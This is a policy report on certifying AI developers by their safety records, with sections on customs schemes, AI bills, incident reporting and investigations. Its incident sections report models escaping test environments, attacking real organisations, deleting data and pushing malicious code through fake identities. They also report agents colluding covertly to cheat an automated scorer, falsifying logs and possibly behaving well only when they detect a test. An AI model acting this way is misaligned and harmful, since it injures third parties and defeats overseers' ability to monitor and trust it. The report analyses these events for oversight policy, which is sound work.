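# Certifying trusted AI developers: which safety records should count, and for how long

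## What is a trusted-developer certificate, and does one exist for AI?

A trusted-developer certificate is a formal status that a public authority, or a private body acting with its approval, gives a company for showing that it manages safety well. The company then faces lighter or faster oversight than its competitors. Such arrangements are common outside AI. Customs authorities, for instance, inspect fewer shipments from importers they trust. The idea is newer for AI developers. As of December 2026, no law in force appears to grant a developer this status based on its safety record, though several laws and proposals come close.

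Trusting a company differs from approving a product. A medicines regulator approves each drug separately, so a manufacturer's next drug starts from the beginning. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would also review each product separately. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to each powerful new model before release. The agency would have 30 days to examine it, with a possible 30 more, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing it. A company with ten harmless releases would wait as long as a company with none. Trusted status would give the company with the better history a shorter wait or fewer checks.

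The usual rewards for certification are speed and fewer inspections. A scheme can also give a certified company a better defence if someone sues it, or access to buyers who prefer or insist on certified suppliers. Certifying the wrong company does little harm to the public if the reward is a faster appointment, but if the reward is legal protection, people the company harms may go without compensation.

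### Terms

The body that grants, suspends and withdraws trusted status is the certifier. The company's safety record consists of the incidents, findings, decisions and repairs that the certifier may take into account. An invented case shows how these differ. On 1 March an AI agent under test at a company gets out of its test environment and enters another firm's computers. The company notices on 20 March. The event is an incident, meaning an event that caused harm or could have, whoever was at fault. In June an outside auditor concludes that the company had not isolated the test environment as the rules required, and that conclusion is a finding. The company disputes it, and the following January a court rules. The ruling is an adjudication: a decision by a court, regulator or other body with the authority to settle the matter. Until January the incident is unadjudicated. (A regulator's formal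 decision can be a finding and an adjudication at once. An auditor's report is only a finding.)

The look-back period is the span of past time from which events count. A certifier with a three-year look-back period ignores anything older, but it must still decide whether to count the three years from the event on 1 March, its discovery on 20 March or the ruling the following January. Counting from the ruling instead of the event can keep the same incident on the company's record ten months longer. A certifier may also want to know the company's exposure, which is the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened, such as releases, users or hours of agent operation.

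A company can lose its status in several ways. Suspension is a temporary loss while the certifier investigates or the company fixes a fault. Revocation is withdrawal after a decision against the company. Lapse means the company did not renew in time, and it implies no fault.

### How customs authorities do it

Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) status is among the most mature examples of trusted status. The EU and the UK both run AEO programmes for businesses that move goods across borders. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax and customs authority, lists two types in its guidance *Find out what types of Authorised Economic Operator status you can apply for*: one simplifies customs procedures, and the other covers security and safety. A business can apply for either or both.

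HMRC checks whether the applicant has complied with tax and customs rules over the last three years. It also examines three years of accounts for evidence that the business is solvent, three years of practical competence in customs matters, and the quality of its record keeping. For the security status, it checks fences, cargo handling and staff screening, in proportion to the size of the business. HMRC staff then visit the premises and test the systems. Approval can take up to 120 days. In the EU, applicants also submit a self-assessment questionnaire, according to the European Commission's *AEO legislation and management instruments*.

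HMRC's three-year compliance check looks for "serious or repeated" breaches, so one small error need not disqualify a business. HMRC also requires evidence that the business has procedures for finding and reporting its own irregularities, and that it has acted on them. A business less than three years old can still apply, and HMRC then uses the latest information available.

The status covers a whole legal entity. HMRC will not grant it to a single site, division or branch, and a group of companies must file a separate application for each entity. A certifier of AI developers would also have to decide how much of a company a certificate covers, since a developer could keep its certified business in one subsidiary and its riskiest research in another.

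In return, the trader gets a lower risk score, which may reduce the number of checks on its documents and goods. Holders can also receive priority treatment when customs does inspect, and faster handling of applications for other customs permissions. Traders in Northern Ireland can get a 70% reduction in the guarantee required for deferred duty. The security status also has some value abroad, because the UK has mutual recognition arrangements with eleven partners, including the EU, the United States and China. The EU programme adds commercial pressure, because a certified trader, or one applying for certification, can ask its business partners for a declaration about their own security. Holders must still comply with customs law and remain subject to some inspections.

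An EU trader's AEO authorisation has no expiry date, but keeping it depends on the trader's conduct. The trader must tell customs without delay if it learns of anything that could affect the authorisation, and customs can suspend or revoke it under the EU's delegated regulation 2015/2446. If officials think they may have grounds to revoke but do not yet have all the facts, they suspend the status, normally for no more than 30 days. If the doubt concerns serious or repeated infringements, the suspension lasts until they have established whether the infringements took place. They can also suspend the status to give a trader time to fix a shortcoming, and a trader that temporarily cannot meet the conditions can request a suspension. Customs revokes the status if the trader no longer meets the conditions. A trader that lost its status for failing in its obligations must wait three years before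 customs will accept a new application, compared with one year for most other customs decisions.

The European Commission's 2023 proposal for customs reform would go further by creating a new category, the "Trust and Check" trader. These traders would give customs access to their electronic records and, in exchange, could release their own goods without waiting for officials to act. They would still need a clean compliance record, but customs would get much of its assurance from monitoring their current activity.

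### California certifies the auditors

The AI law closest to this model is California's SB 813, which covers auditors rather than developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, written by State Senator Jerry McNerney, on 9 September 2026. Its final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, creates "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are AI auditors that a state agency has designated as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. By January 2028 the agency must publish the criteria for designation, which cover technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company the IVO assesses. That company may pay the IVO at market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result.

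The law gives developers no status. They can operate in California without hiring an IVO or undergoing an audit, and the agency must state prominently on its website that its published criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system or model. An audit can still help a developer in court, regardless of the developer's history. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

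Earlier versions of SB 813 would have had private bodies certify developers' work on safety and given certified developers a stronger legal defence. A later draft would have set up a California AI Standards and Safety Commission to oversee AI development and deployment. The signed text includes neither the legal defence nor the commission.

The auditors' records, by contrast, can affect whether they keep their designation. The agency must write procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation that take account of misrepresentations in its reports, conflicts of interest, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on its integrity or competence. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from January 2029 and requires them to keep audit reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation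 Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A future certifier of developers might find those documents useful. The timetable may also shorten, because nine days after signing the laws Newsom issued an executive order that made some of the deadlines about a year earlier. The order also raised the possibility of placing IVOs on site at leading AI companies.

### The bills in Congress

Three bills to regulate the most advanced AI models were before the US Congress or in draft in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each bill would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ a good deal in how they would do this.

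Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest example of product approval. A developer would need permission before releasing each advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Jacobs justifies regulating the whole industry by pointing to models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). As Hashim and colleagues describe them, neither bill would treat a company more leniently or more strictly because of its own past.

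The FRONTIER Act would sort companies into tiers with different duties, as a trust scheme does, but it would sort them by revenue and spending. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, the Act would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" developer has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The bill's look-back period is 36 months, as long as the one in customs, but it applies to a company's accounts. The heaviest duties would fall on very large developers and the lightest on small ones, regardless of their safety records.

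Those duties include an annual audit of whether a large developer has followed its own published safety framework. A very large developer must also retain a licensed IVO for continuous assessment. Large developers must also register. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which they must renew every year. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, but not safety. A developer that let it lapse would owe $10,000 a day but would not lose any trusted status, because the bill grants none.

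The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This roughly means a present or impending risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. The time limits resemble those of a customs suspension, but the order concerns the danger that one model presents now. Past incidents could be used as evidence of that danger, though the summary includes no rule giving them a set weight.

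Verifiers' past records do count, as in California. The regulator would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified failed to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A certifier of developers could borrow from this carefully drafted rule about responsibility for past failures. The newsletter Policy Gradients predicts that verifiers' track records will make them compete for excellence, since no developer wants a verifier known to be slow or incompetent. But developers would choose their own verifiers, and a lenient verifier could also have a reputation for speed and low prices. Much would then depend on how willing the regulator was to revoke licences.

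Details may still change. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill under which state laws that are more protective would survive, and that the full text had not appeared ten days later. Meanwhile, the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has acted on its own, giving leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Like the bills, this demand applies to developers as a class.

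### Proposals from outside government

The closest proposal to a trusted-developer certificate is in a 2025 paper by the policy analyst Dean Ball, who suggested that governments authorise private bodies to certify AI developers that choose to apply. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The certificate fits the definition of trusted status because it belongs to the company and brings a valuable legal benefit. Certification would depend on meeting the private body's standards, so conduct would count from the day a developer joined, and earlier conduct would count only if the body chose to examine it. That choice matters because the body's decision to certify a developer would prevent people harmed by customers' misuse from suing that developer.

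Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, favours a standards body funded by the industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States. Both models leave open whether a company's record would count. The FAA, for example, approves individual aircraft designs, but it also authorises selected manufacturers to carry out some of the approval work on its behalf, which is a form of trust in a company. A similar agency for AI could approve individual systems, authorise selected developers to do some of the approval work, or both.

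The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is perhaps the closest existing arrangement to a trusted-developer certificate. The European Commission tells developers that signing the code will bring them a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than demonstrating compliance by other means. But developers get this easier treatment by committing to future behaviour, so one with a poor record can sign on the same terms as one with a good record.

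### Certifying the company or the model

Supporters of certifying companies can point out that the recent break-outs Jacobs cites began in test environments, so approval at the point of release would have come too late to prevent them. The FRONTIER Act's list of critical safety incidents also includes theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control over a model, both of which can happen before any customer has used it. Preventing them depends on habits of security, supervision and candour inside the company, which carry over from one model to the next. Developers also replace and modify models quickly, while skilled evaluators are scarce, so a regulator that examines every company equally devotes much of its effort to those that need it least. And if honest reporting and prompt repairs earn a company lighter treatment, it has a reason to work on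 them before something goes wrong.

One argument for certifying only models, or particular uses of them, is that a developer's next model may be able to do things that none of its earlier models could, in which case its good record describes weaker systems. A trusted importer's containers next year, by contrast, will mostly resemble this year's, and customs can keep opening a few to check. Mistakes with AI could also be more serious, since a smuggled consignment is usually a limited loss, whereas the federal bills concern events that could kill dozens of people. The same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, and a certificate for its developer does not distinguish between them. A record also takes time to build, so status based on one favours established companies.

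Much of this disagreement is about whether a given danger comes from how a company works or from what a particular model can do. Weak security and slow incident reporting are faults of the company, and past conduct is at least relevant evidence about them. But a developer's good conduct does not show whether its new model can help someone build a biological weapon. The FRONTIER Act already treats the two separately, with an annual audit of how the company follows its framework and a published report, including risk assessments, for each new model. A good record might justify holding that audit every second year, but it would be a poor reason to release a new model without assessing it.

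## What is in an AI developer's safety record, and who establishes the facts?

An annual audit is one of several sources a certifier could use to examine a developer's safety record. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they intend to manage serious risks, and system cards, which describe how a model performed in tests before release. They report some incidents to governments. Employees, journalists and victims of incidents may also provide information. Most of this information originally comes from the developer, which keeps the logs and decides whether anyone searches them.

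### What each source would miss

A safety framework is a set of promises, so a certifier can measure a company's conduct against it but needs evidence of that conduct from elsewhere. System cards come closer to providing it, but they cover only the tests the developer thought to run. In September 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of the behaviour behind several serious incidents that year. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Some models never get a system card. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

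Outside audits should soon be more common. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House's SI Force to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits. A company could meet its pledge by hiring an auditor on 30 December, but a certifier deciding in February may have no audit to read. An audit's usefulness also depends on what the company asks the auditor to examine, since an auditor who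 only checks that the right policies exist will not find an intrusion recorded in test logs.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company is hiding. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on safety when they report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. But employees cannot report what nobody at the company has noticed, and victims may not notice either. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations whose systems its models had entered, and neither had detected the activity.

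Press accounts and public databases are independent of the developer, but they contain errors. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* called two October analyses of one incident a "joint review" by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), although AISI (2026) described Anthropic's work as independent of its own. A certifier relying on the article would mistake two opinions for one. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor. Its entry on Anthropic's July disclosure, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), carries an AI-generated summary and a warning not to treat it as the organisation's official view. Such sources are useful for learning that an incident happened, but a certifier would want better evidence before taking away a company's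 status.

### What developers have to report

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a shorter deadline. The EU has separate incident-reporting duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for the most capable general-purpose models. The code of practice described earlier sets deadlines for reports on the general-purpose models.

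| Rule | Main triggers | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, any suitable authority | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
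| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports from that office |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | No routine publication |
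| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |

The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the deadlines. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in the 2026 incidents described below, so the law may not have required a report of any of them. The most likely exception is OpenAI's, because SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their own logs, but they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and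 lawyers could argue about whether that qualifies.

The EU code is broader because a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is injured. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on systems not yet on the market. If the European Commission investigates both companies, its findings may show how broadly that exemption applies.

All these deadlines run from the moment the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that does not look for incidents may never have a deadline to meet. The two American laws also do not require the developer to tell the victim, though data breach laws sometimes do. OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face whose models had attacked it, according to Tom's Hardware (*OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*).

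The FRONTIER Act would add a federal list of critical safety incidents and, as revised in November, leave more protective state laws in force. One event could then be reportable under three different tests: California's, New York's and the federal one. A certifier comparing two companies would have to check that both had reported incidents under the same test.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The law relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Complete reporting would matter even more under a trust scheme, because gaps that today only leave policymakers less informed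 could then lead to lighter oversight for a company that doesn't deserve it.

### Reports that the certifier cannot see

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, so a certifier within the state government could probably obtain them. A private certifier could not get the reports this way and would have to rely on the yearly summary. If the summary recorded nine incidents across the industry, the certifier could not tell how many of them the applicant had caused.

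There are sensible reasons for secrecy. A detailed report may explain how to repeat an attack or identify a victim who has not yet fixed the weakness. Anthropic said it withheld most of its transcripts in July to protect affected organisations. Companies may also report less freely if competitors can read their reports. But if a certifier grants status based on confidential files, a competitor that suspects a mistake has no evidence to cite, and the public has to trust the certifier.

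The California exemption limits what the public can demand from the agency, but it does not stop a company from handing over its own reports. A certifier could therefore require each applicant to submit every incident report it has filed with any government during the look-back period, and to let the agencies confirm that the list is complete. The certifier could also publish the date, type and current status of each incident, without the technical details, so that competitors could challenge the record. These reports would not cover events outside the legal definitions, so the certifier would need its own, wider definition of an incident and would have to require applicants to disclose whatever met it.

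Without such a duty, even legislators can struggle to get answers. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress told Anthropic that its unwillingness to provide information they had requested was "deeply concerning". They asked for a complete timeline and the full findings of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had been discussing an independent review with the company.

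### How Anthropic's explanation changed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. On 23 July Anthropic began searching its own test logs and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. It identified three incidents the next day, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

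The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs. The incidents came from six of them, in exercises where a model must break into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's instructions stated that the model had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, it did have access, and three models went on to enter real organisations' systems:

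- Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. It continued after its written reasoning had acknowledged that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the public registry removed it.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

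In July Anthropic considered all this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It put most of the blame on how people had set up the tests and less on how the models were disposed to behave. It was somewhat reassured that the most recent model had stopped by itself, but warned that three isolated cases were not a controlled comparison. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* added that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence where it needed several.

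On 9 September Anthropic revised its explanation. Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the logs, changing the evidence to see whether the models acted differently. Mythos 5 continued even when the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop in the original incident may have been luck. Anthropic now attributed the incidents partly to the models' tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and to their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a task. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

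The number of incidents also rose from three to four. The first search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then ran an automated scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe. The September account also states that Opus 4.7 deleted records belonging to the company it attacked, while the July account mentioned only access and extraction.

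A certifier that closed its file on 1 August would have recorded three incidents and a badly configured test. Six weeks later, it would have needed to record four incidents, reckless behaviour by the models and deleted data. Anthropic volunteered both accounts, and its speed in publishing the first was useful to other developers, whom it urged to search their own logs. But the fourth incident came to light because an outside organisation was about to look at the transcripts. A certifier would be wise to mark early explanations as provisional and note who gave them and when, so that later evidence can replace them.

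Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the investigators wide access, including to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with them. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR thinks necessary.

### One incident, two investigators

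AISI, which tests advanced models for the British government, had its own incident in late July, when it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

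Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But most of these actions belonged to one long sequence by a single agent, so the totals are a poor measure of how often each model misbehaved. It is fairer to count runs. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35.

This incident does not clearly belong on one organisation's record. Anthropic built the model that did most of the damage-seeking, but AISI ran the test. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and had given some agents faulty instructions that made the task look impossible within the rules. It accepted that these choices had partly enabled the behaviour. The AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* page lists AISI as the deployer. A certifier could reasonably put the model's conduct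 on Anthropic's record and the weak monitoring on AISI's, but it would need an account detailed enough to separate them.

On 23 October both organisations published further analyses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and AISI's study agreed on many points. Kumari reported that when Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from one point in the log, the model began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. When AISI told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, the attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

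According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggested that improved training may have helped newer models do better, while AISI could not rule out that they were cautious because they recognised a test. The disagreement is fairly narrow, since Anthropic had itself warned in September against reading too much into simulated reruns, but it matters a great deal for a safety record. The certifier can record a repair if training corrected the fault, but the fault may still be there if the models have only become better at spotting tests.

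AISI's technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. It also reports similar problems in models from other companies. The report and AISI's doubts about the newer models together suggest that a certifier should give a bad test result more weight than a good one, at least until testers can show that a model does not behave differently when it suspects it is being watched.

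Both investigators had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic sells the model. AISI had designed the test that went wrong, and its access to models depends on voluntary agreements with developers. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic reportedly did not give AISI its next model, Mythos 5.1, though ITPro could not confirm the reason. Even if that decision was unrelated to the July incident, AISI's dependence on developers for access is a weakness because it gives AISI a reason to be tactful about them.

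### The outside investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI let in outside investigators sooner. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and a separate 91-page analysis appeared the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the separate analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had also hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its own report's main findings.

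They concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer worked so they could cheat on a test in which many tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of the unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

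The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and were unusually open about the terms. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free credits for running GPT-5.6 Sol, and they used about $400,000 worth to analyse the logs. The credits were of little use to METR or Redwood outside the investigation, so they gave the investigators little reason to favour OpenAI. A greater problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents whose logs it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They had little choice, because people could not have read so many long transcripts in the time available.

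OpenAI also controlled what they looked at. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July, although it has acknowledged that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The agreement covered seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. It excluded others that a certifier would want answered: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were any good. The investigation established a great deal about what the agents did but, by design, little about whether OpenAI manages safety well.

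The investigators' access improved over time, though they were never able to question the research model. OpenAI planned a two-day visit and at first provided about 285 transcripts, which it selected by looking for signs of intrusion. It then invited the investigators back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. To test this larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and checked whether it included the agents that wrote them. They estimated that the set covered well over 95% of the relevant activity. They revised their report substantially after each return visit, so a certifier reading the version from the first two days would have had a noticeably worse account.

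OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the broad terms of the engagement. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some edits in response. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text said so. One marked removal concerned how the research model was trained and used. A commenter on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation on very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), required by law if companies would not grant them voluntarily.

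### What accident investigators can do

The NTSB investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents in the United States. It is separate from the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. The president appoints its members for fixed terms and the Senate confirms them. Its investigators can enter premises, inspect records and compel witnesses to give evidence. They decide what to examine and how far back to go.

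The board still depends on the industry's knowledge of the aircraft, so it invites the manufacturer, the airline and others to join an investigation as "parties". The parties supply experts, help gather facts and can propose conclusions, but they may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them. The board's staff write the analysis, and its members vote on the probable cause. The board also publishes a file of the factual evidence so that outsiders can check its reasoning.

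Wijk and colleagues worked under something like the reverse of the NTSB's party system. The company ran the investigation and the outsiders joined it, on terms that the company could refuse to repeat. An AI equivalent of the NTSB would not depend on the company's permission. It would also reduce the load on METR, which was set to review the incidents at all three organisations. A certifier that relies on a single small non-profit has no source for a second opinion.

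The air-crash model of investigation would need changes for AI. A plane crash is hard to miss, but Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed in its logs for months, so an AI board would need the power to order searches before anyone knew that something had gone wrong. Crash investigators also recover a flight recorder that is built to survive the accident and is hard for the airline to alter. In the OpenAI case, by contrast, the developer held the logs, and Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. Investigators may also need to rerun the AI model, as Anthropic did, so the developer would have to preserve the exact version involved and provide the computing power to run it.

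The NTSB does not decide who is legally at fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. This makes it easier for companies to be candid. They might be less candid if a certifier could withdraw a valuable status as soon as such a report appeared. Aviation handles the problem by leaving penalties to the FAA, which builds its own case. An AI certifier could likewise use an investigation board's report to decide what to look into, then make its own finding, which the company could contest.

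## How well does a past record predict future safety?

After investigators have settled what happened in each incident, a certifier still has to use those incidents to predict how safe the company will be over the next few years. For most companies, there is little data to base that prediction on.

### Counts, exposure and clean records

A count of incidents means little unless we also know how much the company's systems were used. Suppose company A had two incidents last year and company B had six. If A's agents ran for one million hours and B's for ten million, B had the lower rate, with 0.6 incidents per million hours compared with A's 2.

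How rare incidents appear also depends on whether they are counted by run or by model. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July occurred in about one in 23,500 of the runs it had reviewed, but they involved three different models. Runs of the same model in the same test environment share the same faults, so thousands of uneventful runs are weaker evidence of safety than thousands of independent trials would be.

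Clean records can mislead too. Take a company that has released 12 models without a serious incident. If every release carried the same risk, p, independently of the others, the chance of 12 clean releases in a row would be (1 − p)¹². The highest risk still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

A record of 12 clean releases therefore cannot rule out a risk of about 22% per release, though the true risk may be far lower. A company with a 20% risk per release would still have 12 clean releases in a row about 7% of the time. Lowering the upper limit on the risk to 5% would take 59 clean releases in a row, and lowering it to 1% would take 299, or almost 25 years at one release a month.

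### How insurers handle short records

Insurers have the same problem when they price cover for a small business that has never made a claim. They use experience rating, which starts from the industry average and moves towards the business's own record as evidence accumulates. This avoids the mistakes of charging nothing for a clean record or doubling the premium after a single accident.

A simple version treats the industry average as if it were a short stretch of the company's own history. Suppose the average is one incident in two years, and the company has had three incidents in three years. The insurer adds the two histories together:

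(1 + 3) / (2 + 3) = 0.8 incidents a year

The company's own record would give 1.0 a year and the industry average 0.5. The estimate is closer to the company's own record because three of the five years come from that record. With three clean years, the company's estimate would be (1 + 0) / (2 + 3) = 0.2, so the insurer would credit its record without assuming that the company is perfectly safe.

The result depends on how much history the insurer borrows. Ten incidents in 20 years is the same average rate as one incident in two years, but borrowing the longer history would lower the estimate for the company with three incidents to (10 + 3) / (20 + 3), or about 0.57 incidents a year. Borrowing a long history makes sense if the companies in an industry are much alike, because most of the variation between their records is then luck. An insurer with thousands of customers can estimate how alike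 they are. A certifier of AI developers would have too few companies to do this well, so it would have to use judgement to decide how much history to borrow, and it should publish its choice so applicants can challenge it.

### The American trucking system

The best-studied attempt to score companies on their safety records comes from American trucking. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck and bus companies (carriers), uses its Safety Measurement System to help decide which carriers to warn or investigate. A trust scheme would be used to identify the best companies rather than the worst, but it would also have to judge them from short and uneven records.

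FMCSA's current method, set out in its *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026), counts violations and crashes for 24 months. Most of the violations come from roadside inspections, usually carried out by state or local officers. The system sorts violations into six categories, such as unsafe driving and vehicle maintenance, and treats crashes as a seventh. Each violation has a severity from 1 to 10, which FMCSA multiplies by 3 for the first six months, by 2 for the next six and by 1 for the second year. A violation of severity 6 therefore counts as 18 when new, 12 after six months, 6 after a year and nothing after two years.

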